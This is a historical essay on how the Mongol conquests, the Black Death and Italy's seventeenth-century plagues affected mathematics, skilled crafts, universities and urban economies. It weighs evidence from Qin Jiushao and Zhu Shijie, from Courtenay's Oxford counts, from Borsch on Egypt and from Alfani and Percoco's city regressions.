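Chinese mathematicians did some of their best work while the Mongols were conquering the country. Qin Jiushao was living on the Sichuan frontier when the Mongols invaded in the 1230s, and he later wrote of spending years among arrows and stones. His treatise of 1247 gave a general method for finding a number from the remainders it leaves when divided by several others. Li Ye was governing a town for the Jin when the Mongols took it in 1232. He escaped in disguise and lived in poverty in the north, where he finished *Sea Mirror of Circle Measurements* in 1248. The two men lived in hostile states and probably never heard of each other.

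In the south, Yang Hui published a series of mathematics books between 1261 and 1275, the year before Hangzhou surrendered. He preserved older methods that would otherwise have vanished, including an eleventh-century version of Pascal's triangle. Zhu Shijie travelled the reunited country as a teacher for more than 20 years, and in 1303 he published *Jade Mirror of the Four Unknowns*, in which he solved problems with up to four unknowns.

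Li and Zhu worked with the "celestial element", a name for the unknown in an equation, like the modern x. Suppose a field is 7 paces longer than it is wide and covers 228 square paces. If the width is x, the length is x + 7 and the area is x² + 7x, so

x² + 7x − 228 = 0.

The solver used small rods on a counting board to set out the numbers 1, 7 and −228 in a column. Each number's place showed which power of x it belonged to, just as each digit's place in 228 shows whether it stands for hundreds, tens or units. To multiply the expression by x, the solver only had to move every number one place.

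He then found the answer one digit at a time. A width of 10 accounts for 100 + 70 = 170 square paces and leaves 58. Writing x as 10 + y turns the equation into y² + 27y − 58 = 0, and y = 2 solves it, because 4 + 54 = 58. So the field is 12 paces wide and 19 long. The same routine works for much harder equations, and Qin used it on one containing the tenth power of the unknown. The English mathematician William Horner published essentially the same procedure in 1819.

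Guo Shoujing's calendar was a much larger project, which only a state could have paid for. Like Hulegu at Maragha, Kublai funded astronomy on a scale that few rulers could match. He ordered a new calendar in 1276, within months of taking Hangzhou. Guo found that the observatory's old sphere, made in Kaifeng in the 1050s, was about four degrees out for Beijing, so he built new instruments and sent observers to 27 sites across the empire. His calendar came into force in 1281 and had a year of 365.2425 days, the same length as in the Gregorian calendar, which Europe began to adopt in 1582.

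These dates make it hard to argue that the conquests stopped mathematics. But the mathematics in books from the 1240s may look newer than it was, partly because earlier works did not survive. A preface to Zhu's book of 1303 lists earlier works on the celestial element by northern authors, all now lost. Much of the method therefore probably took shape under the Jin, after the Jurchen conquest and before or during the Mongol one.

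### How China forgot the celestial element

No Chinese mathematician is known to have carried this algebra further after 1303. By the sixteenth century, under the native Ming dynasty, even well-read mathematicians could not follow it. Gu Yingxiang, a Ming official who published an edition of Li Ye's *Sea Mirror* in 1550, cut out the celestial-element working because he did not understand it. The abacus, which had replaced counting rods by then, was faster for a merchant's sums but had no natural place to lay out a column of coefficients. The civil service examinations did not reward advanced mathematics, so few people had a reason to learn from the last teachers.

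The celestial element was lost in China for generations. In the eighteenth century Mei Juecheng, who had learned European algebra at the Qing court, reread the old books and realized that it was the same kind of algebra. Scholars recovered Zhu's *Jade Mirror* around 1800. The method had spread to Korea and Japan through his earlier textbook, which disappeared from China but survived in Korea. Japanese mathematicians built on it in the seventeenth century.

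Norberg's argument that the Ming did more harm than the Mongols has some support here, because the books, though not their readers, survived Mongol rule. But the creative work had stopped about 65 years before the Ming took power. The Mongols may have contributed to this by suspending the examinations for decades, which at first pushed some educated men into mathematics and medicine but gave them no lasting career there. The epidemics and civil wars of the fourteenth century may also have killed the few remaining teachers. The evidence is not good enough to choose between these explanations.

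### Was the Song economy already slowing?

The best economic figures stop just before the Jurchen conquest. In their revised estimates, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, measure each series against its level in 1840, which they set at 100:

| Year | GDP per head | Population | Total GDP | Industrial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1020 | 169.6 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 11.4 |
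| 1120 | 122.1 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 26.6 |
| 1400 | 127.6 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 15.9 |
| 1500 | 131.8 | 28.4 | 37.4 | 26.9 |

Income per head in 1840 was about $600 in 1990 international dollars, so the figure for 1020 is a little over $1,000. By 1120, before the Jurchen attacked, it had fallen by 28%. Population had grown faster than farmland, so this looks like an efflorescence fading by itself, much as Goldstone and Mokyr would expect. But falling incomes do not show that the Song had stopped inventing, because industrial output more than doubled over the same century and Su Song built his clock in the middle of it. Iron output is no better a guide to timing, because Robert Hartwell's estimate of about 125,000 tons is for 1078, half a century before Kaifeng fell, and later research has substantially revised his work.

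There are no estimates of output or income per head between 1120 and 1400, a period that includes the Jin, the Southern Song and all of Mongol rule. Income per head was about the same in 1400 as in 1120, and the difference is well within the margin of error, which is estimated at 5 to 15% for the Ming. But total output and industrial output were each about 40% lower in 1400, and they did not return to their 1120 levels until the late fifteenth century. Because the Ming ruled a larger territory, output within the Song's 1120 borders probably fell even further.

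The gap also makes it impossible to divide the losses among the Jurchen, the Mongols, the epidemics and the wars that brought the Ming to power. Broadberry and colleagues criticize Peter Solar, an economic historian who argued that Europe overtook China in the Middle Ages, on similar grounds. This criticism also weakens their own claim in the 2017 paper that China had fallen behind Italy by 1300.

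### Continuity or a break

The traditional picture of the Mongols as barbaric oppressors comes partly from their enemies, since Ming officials compiled the official history of the Yuan soon after their own dynasty had driven the Mongols out. Modern historians created another problem by specializing in either the Song or the late Ming and leaving the years between to others. The publisher's description of Smith and von Glahn (2003), *The Song-Yuan-Ming Transition in Chinese History*, which Margins carries, calls the Yuan a "black hole" that split Chinese history in two. Readers who see an inventive society before the Yuan and a different one after it are likely to suspect that a catastrophe came between them.

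The book instead treats the early twelfth to the late fifteenth centuries as one long transition with its own character. In his chapter, Li Bozhong argues that population, farming and technology did not reach a turning point in the fourteenth century in the lower Yangzi, the rich region around Hangzhou and Suzhou. He is answering an older generation of historians, notably Mark Elvin, who held that Chinese technology advanced rapidly until about then and mostly stood still afterwards. Even Elvin's turning point came some decades after the Mongols had conquered the south, and he explained it mainly by a shortage of new land, fewer foreign contacts and a change in how philosophers thought about nature.

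The case for continuity is much stronger for the lower Yangzi than for the north, where the registered population collapsed. It is also stronger for farms and towns than for invention, because people can go on using good techniques for centuries without improving them.

The south escaped the Jurchen conquest, so it is a reasonable comparison for the north. It remained rich and inventive for another century and a half, so the loss of Kaifeng did not end the Song's innovative period, although the south was less self-sufficient than this suggests because it took in refugees from the north. War also helped the development of gunpowder weapons. Song defenders used the fire lance, a tube that shot out burning gunpowder, against attackers in 1132, and one of the oldest surviving metal guns dates from about 1288, under the Yuan.

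The effect of the Mongol conquest is harder to judge because the Mongols ruled all of China after 1279, leaving no unconquered region for comparison. In the north, the conquest probably destroyed skills that nobody replaced, although we cannot tell from the registers which ones. In the south, it left most people, books and workshops in place, and mathematics and astronomy did well for a generation afterwards. If the Mongols stopped China's progress as a whole, they must have done so slowly, by changing how the country was governed or by leaving damage that influenced what their successors did.

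Some evidence supports the second possibility. Broadberry and colleagues report that the early Ming assigned households to fixed occupations and places, and forced a sixth of the population to move onto land devastated under the Mongols. They quote William Guanglin Liu's description of the regime as "the largest command economy in the pre-industrial world". They estimate that government took up 8.6% of output in 1400, compared with 2.4% in 1120. The Ming could have responded to the empty countryside without dictating where people lived and what work they did, but they would have had far less empty land to fill without the wars of the previous two centuries.

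## The Black Death and the loss of skilled people

The Black Death killed people but left books, tools, workshops and fields largely intact, so it shows better than any invasion what happens when a society suddenly loses much of its tacit knowledge. It was also a common shock, one that strikes many centres at once, so that having several centres gives little protection. A town that lost its only bell-founder in 1349 could not count on hiring one from the next town.

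### How many people died

The plague reached the Crimea in 1346, Sicily in October 1347 and the last parts of Russia in 1353. The economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, surveyed the research on its effects. Jedwab and colleagues put the death toll in Europe and the Middle East at 30 to 50% of the population. Their average for 274 European places is about 40%, though some historians argue for as much as 60%. The estimates differ greatly from place to place:

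| Place | Estimated share of people who died |
|---|---|
| England | about 55% |
| Italy | about 50% |
| Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal | 20–35% |
| Trento | 80% |
| Florence and Venice | 60% |
| Verona | 45% |
| Barcelona | 36% |
| Lübeck | 30% |

Losses from the Black Death varied between cities, and Milan lost relatively few people. Jedwab and colleagues found that a city's size, density and trade links barely predicted its losses. Cities did worse if the plague reached them early in the pandemic or in the months before summer, but much of the variation seems to have been luck.

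Most of these figures come from places where clerks kept good records. In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) object to applying them to the whole continent. They used pollen to look for the loss of farm workers. When too few people are left to plough, less cereal pollen settles in nearby lakes, and pollen from shrubs and young trees replaces it. They compared 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands, covering the century before the plague and the century after. According to ScienceAlert's *New pollen study argues the Black Death was not as catastrophic*, farming shrank dramatically in southern Sweden, central Italy and Greece, showed no clear drop in Catalonia or Czechia, and grew in Poland, the Baltic countries and central Spain.

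Pollen measures farming rather than deaths, however. A region could lose many people and still show little change in its pollen if the survivors kept farming the good fields. The pollen makes a uniform death rate of 50% very hard to believe, but it does not show that people in Catalonia or Poland were safe.

The risk also depended on a person's rank and work. Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* reports that about 24% of the great landholders in England died, compared with 40 to 45% of the clergy. Priests were exposed to the disease when they visited the dying. Nearly everyone at a medieval university was a cleric of some kind, so one might expect the universities to have suffered heavy losses.

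### Workshops without masters

The economic historian Pamuk (2007) notes in *The Black Death and the origins of the ‘Great Divergence’ across Europe* that the plague seems to have killed more people of working age than children or the old. If so, it was more likely to kill a master than a young apprentice. An apprentice whose master died three years into a seven-year term might have the tools and the customers but only part of the training. He could look for another master, if one had survived, or set up on his own half-trained. Such losses could eliminate a craft from a region if it depended on two or three people rather than many masters.

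Towns replaced their dead quickly. In the plague year, York admitted more than four times as many new freemen (people with the right to trade there) as before. Orvieto gave newcomers citizenship and ten years free of tax, and other towns offered free housing or immediate guild membership. Guilds that admitted strangers immediately presumably checked their training less carefully.

Wages are a rough check on whether the plague made skilled workers scarcer relative to labourers. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350 and those of skilled workers by 27%, so the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay fell by about a third. If the plague had destroyed the crafts, that ratio should have risen sharply, because few skilled workers would have been left. The pay gap narrowed across Europe in the following decades. Pamuk thinks falling interest rates helped, because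 they encouraged people to invest in training.

But these figures come mainly from masons and other building workers, who were common in every large town. They suggest that ordinary crafts survived well and do not show whether rare ones, such as making astronomical instruments, did too.

### Oxford and the other universities

The classic account of a decline in learning is Anna Campbell's *The Black Death and Men of Learning* (1931). For the universities, she relied heavily on what people wrote at the time. Patrons cited the pestilence as a reason for founding a college or granting a university privileges, and universities, rulers and eminent scholars complained that learning had decayed. She also used indirect evidence, such as universities that disappeared or struggled after 1348.

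These documents show that educated people felt a serious loss, but are a poor measure of its size. A university asking for money or privileges had a strong incentive to describe itself as ruined, and some of the complaints Campbell collected did not mention plague.

In *The Effect of the Black Death on English Higher Education* (1980), the historian William Courtenay counted scholars. Jedwab and colleagues cite his figures for Oxford: 1,192 students in 1320–39, 1,086 in 1340–59 and 1,547 in 1380–99. By these figures, the number of students fell by only 9% in the period that included the plague, and by 1380–99 it was 30% above its 1320–39 level, although the population of England and Wales had fallen by almost half.

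The real fall was probably larger than 9%, because nearly half of the period 1340–59 came before the plague. If about 60 students a year arrived until the end of 1348, as before, then about 50 a year arrived afterwards, a drop of 16%. The recovery may also have been weaker than it looks, because more records survive from the later decades. Oxford kept no general register of new students until the sixteenth century, so historians have to collect names from college accounts, bishops' registers and similar records. Even so, a fall of 16% is small for a country that had lost around half its people.

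Courtenay concluded that fewer Oxford scholars died than the national toll would suggest. The scholars were mostly young, and many could leave town. University College Oxford dates the plague in the city from November 1348 to June 1349 but does not know exactly what happened to its members. Another historian, Guy Lytle, quoted in the encyclopedia article *St Scholastica Day riot*, called the effect on the university "an open question".

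Courtenay suspected that the plague did more harm to the grammar schools, whose pupils would have reached Oxford years later. The schools do show signs of disruption. The translator John Trevisa wrote in 1385 that since the first plague English schoolmasters had switched from French to English to teach Latin.

Oxford's most original work before the plague was on the mathematics of motion, by a group of scholars associated mainly with Merton College. In 1328 Thomas Bradwardine tackled a problem in Aristotle's physics. Scholars took Aristotle to mean that speed is proportional to force divided by resistance, which implies that even a child pushing a cathedral would move it very slowly. Bradwardine proposed that doubling the speed requires squaring the ratio of force to resistance. In modern notation,

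speed = k log(force ÷ resistance).

Under Bradwardine's rule, if a force-to-resistance ratio of 3 gives a certain speed, a ratio of 9 gives twice that speed. When force and resistance are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and nothing moves. The rule is wrong, but it was a clever way to treat speed as a mathematical function. Bradwardine's successors worked out that a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at its average speed for the same time.

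Bradwardine died of plague in August 1349, weeks after becoming archbishop of Canterbury. He had left Oxford in about 1335, so the university did not lose a teacher when he died. John Dumbleton, a younger member of the group, probably died around the same time. But William Heytesbury lived until the early 1370s and became chancellor of the university, and Richard Swineshead seems to have finished his *Book of Calculations*, the group's most advanced work, around 1350.

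No comparable generation followed the Oxford Calculators at their university. Their work continued in Paris, where Nicole Oresme represented speeds as heights on a diagram and proved their rule about average speed from the area of a triangle. Italian professors were still teaching the works of Heytesbury and Swineshead in the fifteenth century. The plague may have contributed to Oxford's decline, but enough of the group's members and writings survived for study of the subject to continue elsewhere.

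New universities also opened. Macmillan's *The Black Death, 1346–1353*, a textbook chapter, attributes this partly to the need for priests and partly to rich survivors who wanted to be known as patrons. Its best-known example is Prague, which the emperor Charles IV chartered in 1348. But the pope had approved the university in January 1347, before the plague reached Sicily. Many German universities began because of the split between rival popes from 1378, when French universities expelled German students who supported the pope in Rome. The growth in universities therefore shows that Europe still had teachers and money, but it is weak evidence that the plague encouraged learning.

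### High wages and growing towns

At first the plague made most survivors poorer. Farmers left crops in the fields, trade broke down and prices jumped. English real wages fell by about 20% in two years. Then labour became expensive. Pamuk estimates that between the 1340s and the mid-fifteenth century, real wages roughly doubled in most of the cities he studied. People ate more meat and cheese, drank more beer and bought more manufactured goods, which helped the crafts that survived.

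In *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*, Jedwab and colleagues also compared how 165 cities recovered. For every 10% of its population that died, a city was 8.7% smaller in 1400, but on average the difference had disappeared by 1500. Cities recovered mainly because people moved in from the countryside, especially to places on coasts, rivers and old Roman roads. Winchester and Narbonne never recovered, while Hamburg and Liège grew rapidly.

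Medieval population figures can be unreliable. The survey puts Florence's return to its old population at 30 years in one passage and many centuries in another. The longer estimate is far more likely, since a tax census of 1427 found only about 40,000 people in a city that had probably held 100,000 before the plague. Population is also an imperfect guide to skill, because farm workers can replace dead weavers in the population count before they know how to weave.

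High wages normally disappear because, as Mokyr noted, population growth uses up the gain, until wages are back at the one level where births and deaths balance. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, built a model to explain why European incomes stayed higher. It works as follows:

1. The plague kills workers, so each survivor has more land and earns more.
2. People who have enough bread spend their extra income on cloth, pots and furniture, which mostly come from towns.
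3. Workers move to the towns, which are so dirty and crowded that more people die there than are born.
4. Rulers tax the extra income to pay for wars, and their armies spread disease. Growing trade spreads it too.
5. The extra deaths hold the population down, so wages stay high.

Higher wages raise the death rate over part of the wage range, so births and deaths balance at both a low wage and a high one, with a tipping point between them. After a small epidemic, wages fall back to the low level, but the Black Death pushed them past the tipping point and they settled at the high level. Voigtländer and Voth argue that China did not make this jump because its cities were healthier and it had fewer wars.

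The model includes no new technology, yet they report that it can account for Europe's higher incomes and larger towns in 1700. Europe's later wealth therefore does not by itself show that the plague made people more inventive.

The model does not easily explain southern Europe, because Italy had large, unhealthy cities and many wars, yet its wages still fell back. Pamuk found that unskilled wages in Antwerp, Amsterdam and London rose relative to those in Florence by about 0.25% a year between 1350 and 1600, a total rise of nearly 90%. He thinks differences in labour markets and other institutions were part of the reason. Italy's later plagues may also have contributed.

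### Did scarce labour encourage invention?

In *The World the Plague Made* (2022), the historian James Belich argues that the Black Death encouraged labour-saving innovation. The plague halved the population but left the land, buildings, animals and coin, so the average survivor had about twice as much of everything. Workers were scarce and many people had money to spend, which gave employers a strong reason to replace muscle with machines. Belich points to greater use of water power, improved iron-making, guns, and larger ships that needed fewer sailors for each ton of cargo. He explains printing similarly, since copying books by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. He argues that these changes later helped Europeans build overseas empires.

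Employers had an incentive to save labour, and book production per head rose before printing. But employers could save labour without inventing anything. Many English landlords switched from grain to sheep, which need fewer workers, and England had fewer grain mills after the plague because it had less grain to grind.

The dates also fit poorly with the idea that scarce labour after the plague drove people to invent ways of saving it. Europeans already had guns, blast furnaces and mechanical clocks before 1347, and Gutenberg did not print his Bible until the 1450s. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no improvement in the efficiency of farming until the mid-sixteenth century, according to *Plagued by dear labour* (2014), a university reading list. Farming employed most people, so a general rush to save labour should have shown up there.

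A smaller population also has fewer potential inventors and fewer customers for specialized goods. Belich's argument therefore works best for techniques that already existed and became worth using more widely. It is much harder to show that scarce labour caused a particular invention, and the Middle East had scarce labour too.

### England and Egypt

Egypt was prosperous in the early fourteenth century, and the plague killed as many as a third of its people. In *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), the historian Stuart Borsch explains why Egypt's economy afterward did so much worse than England's.

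English farms depended on rain. When half the workers in a village died, the survivors could abandon the poorest fields and farm the best ones, so each of them produced more. In Egypt, farming depended on the Nile's yearly flood, which villagers guided through canals into large basins. They held the water behind dykes until the soil was soaked, then let it out so they could sow. The canals silted up and the dykes wore away, so people had to repair them every year.

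This work did not shrink with the population. Suppose a district needs 6,000 days of digging a year. With 300 workers, each digs for 20 days. If 120 die, each survivor has to dig for about 33 days. If they fall short, water breaks through the dykes in some places and fails to reach others, and even villages that did their share lose their harvests. Farmers then flee or turn to banditry, leaving even fewer people to repair the dykes.

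Landlords widened the difference between England and Egypt. English lords lived on their estates and competed for workers. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but a lord with empty fields had a strong reason to pay more. Egypt's landholders were mostly Mamluk officers who lived in Cairo and held temporary rights to the income of scattered villages, so they had much less to gain from repairing a dyke that would benefit the next holder.

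Borsch's account of the irrigation system is more convincing than his wage figures. He claims that by the mid-fifteenth century real wages in Egypt had fallen to less than a third of their level before the plague. Pamuk objects that Borsch based this figure on the pay of custodians, doorkeepers and water carriers at one religious foundation, and ignored much larger collections of data. In Pamuk's estimates, Egyptian wages rose after the plague, then fell in the fifteenth century to roughly their level before it. That is still much worse than in England, where wages stayed high. Egypt's population probably did not return to its old level until the nineteenth century.

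Plague did not always have this effect in the Middle East. *Plagues Wages and Economic Change*, by Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller, links the earlier pandemic that began under the emperor Justinian to high wages in the first centuries of Islam, and those wages to the golden age in which Baghdad flourished.

The historian Ibn Khaldun was a teenager in Tunis when the plague killed his parents and several of his teachers. In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), the introduction to his world history, he described emptied towns and weakened dynasties, and wrote that "civilization decreased with the decrease of mankind" (Franz Rosenthal's translation).

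He also explained how a shrinking city loses its crafts. When people become poorer, they stop buying luxuries, so goldsmiths, painters and copyists can no longer make a living. Some change trades, and others die without training a successor, until nobody knows the craft. In this account, a craft can die out for lack of customers even if its masters survive. However, he was describing declining cities in general, and plague was only one possible cause of decline. He thought the crafts and sciences were still flourishing in Cairo, where he later settled, and he had heard that philosophy was thriving in Christian Europe.

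Eastern Europe shows that politics mattered as well as irrigation. Lords there imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, by which time it had almost disappeared in England. Scarce workers are worth more to a lord who can force them to stay, but they are harder to keep if nearby towns will take them in, and Western Europe had more such towns.

### Did the plague end an innovative era?

The plague came too late to have started Europe's slowdown. By the early fourteenth century, Europe's population had already stopped growing, food was expensive and famines were frequent. The timing fits Egypt's decline better, because Egypt's economy was doing well until the plague arrived.

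Which cities the Black Death hit hardest was largely a matter of luck, so comparing them is fairer than most historical comparisons. By 1500, the population gap between badly and lightly hit cities had closed. Florence lost a far larger share of its people than Milan, yet by the 1430s it had Brunelleschi's dome and was one of the most inventive cities in Europe. Comparing cities misses some of the harm, though, because many of the people who refilled the worst-hit cities came from places that had suffered less. When Jedwab and colleagues compared whole regions, they found that for every 10% of the population that died, the population in 1400 was 13 to 15% smaller, a larger loss than they found for individual cities.

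The plague killed teachers and master craftsmen everywhere, and learning and the crafts depended on them. In most of Europe, enough of them survived to train replacements, and high wages and cheap credit gave young people the means to learn. Oxford lost its lead in the mathematics of motion to Paris and Italy. Astronomy also continued in Damascus, where Ibn al-Shatir made a famous sundial for the great mosque in 1371, more than 20 years after the plague.

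Rare crafts that died with their last master would have left few records, so Europe may have lost more than historians can tell. The clearest lasting damage was in Egypt, where the plague returned for centuries and landholders had little reason to repair the dykes between outbreaks.

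## The Italian plagues of 1575 to 1657 and lasting urban decline

Plague kept returning to Europe for centuries after the Black Death. Italy's seventeenth-century epidemics were its worst since 1348, and they came just as English and Dutch manufacturers were winning markets that Italian cities had long dominated. Northern Italy was still one of the richest parts of Europe in 1600, but by 1700 it had fallen behind the Netherlands and England. Some economic historians think plague was a main reason.

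### Three epidemics

The epidemic of 1575–77 entered Italy from central Europe and struck Venice, Milan, Padua and Verona. Most villages escaped it, even those close to infected cities, and country people soon moved into the cities and replaced those who had died.

Plague next crossed the Alps in October 1629, with troops on their way to fight over the succession to the duchy of Mantua. By the summer of 1630 it had spread across almost all of northern Italy, and it later reached Tuscany. It killed about two million people in northern Italy, 30 to 35% of the population. The last great epidemic came from Spain by way of Sardinia and reached Naples in April 1656, Rome in June and Genoa in July. It killed 30 to 43% of the people in the Kingdom of Naples, which covered the southern mainland.

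The economists Alfani and Percoco (2014), in *Plague and long-term development*, a working paper that they later revised, collected death rates for individual cities:

| Epidemic | Cities with a death rate | Median | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1575–77 | 11 | 22% | Brescia, 44% | Vicenza, 8% |
| 1629–31 | 32 | 38% | Mantua, 72% | Pistoia, 2% |
| 1656–57 | 16 | 48% | Bari, 78% | Melfi, 5% |

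Mantua's figure includes people who died in a siege. Among the larger cities, Venice lost 33% of its people in 1630 and Verona 61%, but Florence only 14%. In 1656 Naples and Genoa each lost about half of their people. Rome lost less, between 8 and 19% depending on the estimate, because its health officials confined the disease to certain quarters.

### Why the cities could not refill

Guido Alfani's *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy* (2011; revised journal version 2013) proposes that Italy suffered more than northern Europe because plague reached its countryside as well as its towns. Northern cities had plague more often. Amsterdam had six outbreaks between 1602 and 1664, the worst of which killed 12 to 16% of its people. Yet it grew from 54,000 inhabitants in 1600 to about 200,000 in 1700, because the villages around it were mostly healthy and had young people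 to spare. London nearly tripled in size in the same way. Over the seventeenth century, plague killed 8 to 10% of the population in England, 11 to 14% in France and 15 to 25% in the Dutch Republic.

Alfani calls the difference "territorial pervasiveness", the share of an area's communities, villages included, that an epidemic infects. Two epidemics that are equally deadly inside a city can have very different consequences. Suppose a city of 100,000 loses 30,000 people, and another 300,000 live in the surrounding countryside. If plague spares the villages, the city can regain its population once a tenth of the villagers move in. If the villages also lose 30%, they have 90,000 people of their own to replace, and a farm worker can find land and better pay without leaving home.

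To measure pervasiveness, Alfani used parish burial registers from 87 communities in northern Italy. For each place, he averaged annual burials in 1624–28, excluding the highest and lowest years, and compared this normal level with the worse of 1629 and 1630. He counted a rise of at least 50% as a crisis, because after such a loss the children born that year will be too few to replace themselves fully, even if they make full use of their capacity to recover. Liguria, the region around Genoa, served as a check on the method because plague hardly entered it in 1630. Burials jumped there only around the town of Rapallo, where chroniclers had reported plague.

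Outside Liguria, only 1 of 19 cities and 4 of 50 rural communities escaped the plague of 1629–30. In the English county of Devon, 43% of parishes had no plague epidemic between 1565 and 1666. The comparison is a little unfair because the English figure counts an epidemic only where burials at least doubled. But burials in the worst-hit Italian communities rose to ten times the normal level or more, so the difference in definitions cannot explain most of the gap.

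The evidence for Alfani's hypothesis is weaker for the Kingdom of Naples in 1656 than for northern Italy in 1630. In the two provinces nearest to the worst of the outbreak, plague infected about 90% of the rural districts, but in northern Calabria it infected only 16%. Across the ten provinces that Alfani lists, it infected about half.

Venice took 70 to 80 years to regain its population, and Naples did not regain its own until about 1740. Italians married and had children quickly after the epidemics, as people usually did, and the northern population grew by a little over 0.5% a year. Even at 0.6%, a region that has lost 30% of its people needs 60 years to replace them, and almost nobody was moving to Italy from outside.

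### What "a lower growth path" means

A slow recovery would not by itself show that plague did permanent harm. Alfani and Percoco tested for permanent harm with a model in which a city can have more than one stable size, each of which economists call an equilibrium. Merchants settle where there are weavers, dyers and customers, and weavers settle where there are merchants. These attractions remain after a small loss of population, so newcomers replace the dead. But after a large loss the merchants may leave too, and the city then settles at a smaller size that is just as stable.

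In simplified form, their equation is

g₂ = α + βg₁ + other factors,

where g₁ is the change in a city's share of the Italian population between 1600 and 1650, g₂ is the change between 1650 and 1700, and α is a constant. If β is −1, cities regained everything they had lost. If β is 0, they regained nothing, and a value in between means that they regained part of it. Because plague was not the only thing that changed the size of cities before 1650, they used only the part of g₁ that a city's death rate in 1630 could predict.

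The 2014 version applied this to 35 cities. For the 12 that plague had also struck in 1575–77, β was −0.54 by 1700 and −0.45 by 1800, so a city whose share of the population had dropped from 2% to 1.4% would have climbed back to about 1.7% by 1700 and stayed near there for another century. On this "lower growth path", the city grew again but never caught up with where it would otherwise have been.

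Alfani and Percoco found no significant effect for the other 23 cities and concluded that these cities had recovered quickly. They suggested that an earlier plague left a city "frail", so the next one did more lasting damage even if it killed the same share of people. For example, a city that had taken in many outsiders after 1577 might have found it hard to attract as many again.

This conclusion was shaky. In their model, a β of zero means that a city did not recover at all, and their estimate for the 23 cities by 1700 was −0.19, with a margin of error from roughly −1.5 to 1.1. That range is compatible with both a full recovery and no recovery.

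The claim that only twice-struck cities suffered should be treated as an early result, because the stated findings of the later versions omit the condition about 1575. By 2016, Alfani and Percoco reported lasting decline in the cities that the 1629–30 plague hit severely, regardless of what had happened to them before. The published article, also called *Plague and long-term development* (Alfani and Percoco, 2019), reaches the same conclusion from a larger set of 56 cities. In a summary for the Economic History Society, Alfani (2019) says that the effects lasted until 1800 and also sets no condition about 1575.

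A model of shares cannot detect harm that hit every city equally, so the published article also looks at totals. The share of northern Italians living in towns of more than 5,000 people fell from 20.4% in 1600 to 16.1% in 1700, a drop of about a fifth. The 2014 version cites an estimate for the centre and north together that falls only from 18.4% to 16.9%. In Spain, the share of people living in cities of more than 10,000 fell by 21% over the century, about twice as much as in central and northern Italy, although plague killed a smaller part of the Spanish population. Something other than plague must have reduced the urban share in Spain, and it may have done so in Italy too.

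### Skilled workers and tax revenue

A plague could permanently damage a city if the city lost skills as well as people. After the plague of 1575–77, Venice recruited skilled workers from other cities against the wishes of its guilds, which controlled entry to each trade. It could do this because many manufacturing cities had escaped the plague. Unskilled workers were easy to find in the villages, so the gap between skilled and unskilled pay widened, whereas in Florence after the Black Death it had narrowed.

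In 1630 plague struck all the main manufacturing cities of the north within months, so every city wanted to hire and none had workers to spare. The historian Brian Pullan, whom Alfani and Percoco quote, wrote that the epidemic "had created labour shortages crippling to industry" in Venice. Milan recovered faster than most places, but partly by luring skilled workers and merchants away from Como, Cremona and Bergamo. For a century or more, plague had mostly killed the poor, but when 30 to 50% of a city died, many master craftsmen must have been among the dead.

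Cremona nearly lost its craft of violin making when plague killed Girolamo Amati, the city's leading maker, in 1630. His son Nicolò survived, largely by luck. With few competitors left, Nicolò began to take apprentices from outside the family, and Cremona went on to produce the instruments of Guarneri and Stradivari. Plague probably also killed Giovanni Paolo Maggini, the leading maker in nearby Brescia, which never regained its importance in the trade. Less famous crafts that had only one master left may have been lost.

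Alfani also argues that plague weakened Italian governments. Fewer people produced less, so rulers had less to tax and could not pay for armies as large as their rivals'. The independent Italian states did lose most of their remaining ability to fight wars on their own in the seventeenth century. The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Alfani gives no figures for revenue before and after the epidemics, and the Italian states had been losing power since the foreign invasions that began in 1494.

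### Was Italy already in decline?

The older explanation is that Italian industry was losing to foreign competition before the plague arrived. Guild rules kept wages and standards high, which made Italian cloth expensive, and English and Dutch producers sold lighter, cheaper cloth to the same customers. Venice's woollen output peaked in 1602, a generation before the epidemic. The relative fall in Florentine wages that Pamuk found also began long before 1630. The historian Karl Helleiner thought stagnation would probably have held back Italy's population even without the plagues.

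Other historians doubt there was much of a collapse. Domenico Sella argued that the countryside made up for part of the cities' losses, because manufacturers moved production to villages, where labour was plentiful and guild rules did not apply. Paolo Malanima holds that the plague raised survivors' living standards, and he dates Italy's worst crisis to the eighteenth century.

Alfani replies that the Italian economies were still strong on the eve of the 1629 epidemic. Venice's woollen industry partly supports him, since it peaked only 25 years after a terrible plague, so the city could still recover from a disaster in the late sixteenth century. He accepts that rural industry grew, but he and Percoco point out that it increasingly made semi-finished silk and cheaper goods, leaving the more profitable work to others. Alfani also argues that the loss of customers at home mattered because governments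 everywhere were protecting their own manufacturers, and a producer without a large home market found it hard to reach the scale needed to compete abroad.

The dispute is partly about the conditions under which plague did harm. In his 2019 summary, Alfani writes that the epidemic struck "at the worst possible moment" and that much of its power to damage the economy came from the context. He thereby concedes a good deal to the older view, because without English and Dutch competitors the Italian cities might have had time to rebuild.

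Florence lost only 14% of its people, a far smaller share than Venice or Verona, yet its woollen industry also shrank in the seventeenth century. Plague therefore cannot be the whole explanation for Italy's decline. Italy would probably have lost some of its lead to competition anyway, and the plague probably made the loss faster and harder to reverse in the cities it hit worst.

### Evidence on science and invention

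None of this evidence measures innovation. Alfani and Percoco use city size as a proxy for economic growth, but it is a much poorer proxy for new ideas. Naples was Italy's largest city before 1656, with about 300,000 people, but Galileo did his later work in and around Florence, which was about a quarter as large.

The direct evidence is thin, mostly individual careers. Galileo finished *Two New Sciences*, his most important work on motion and the strength of materials, several years after the plague. Evangelista Torricelli made the first mercury barometer in Florence in the 1640s. In 1661 Marcello Malpighi, who was teaching at Bologna, reported seeing the tiny vessels that carry blood from arteries to veins. Bologna had suffered badly in 1630, so a severe epidemic did not prevent first-rate science there a generation later.

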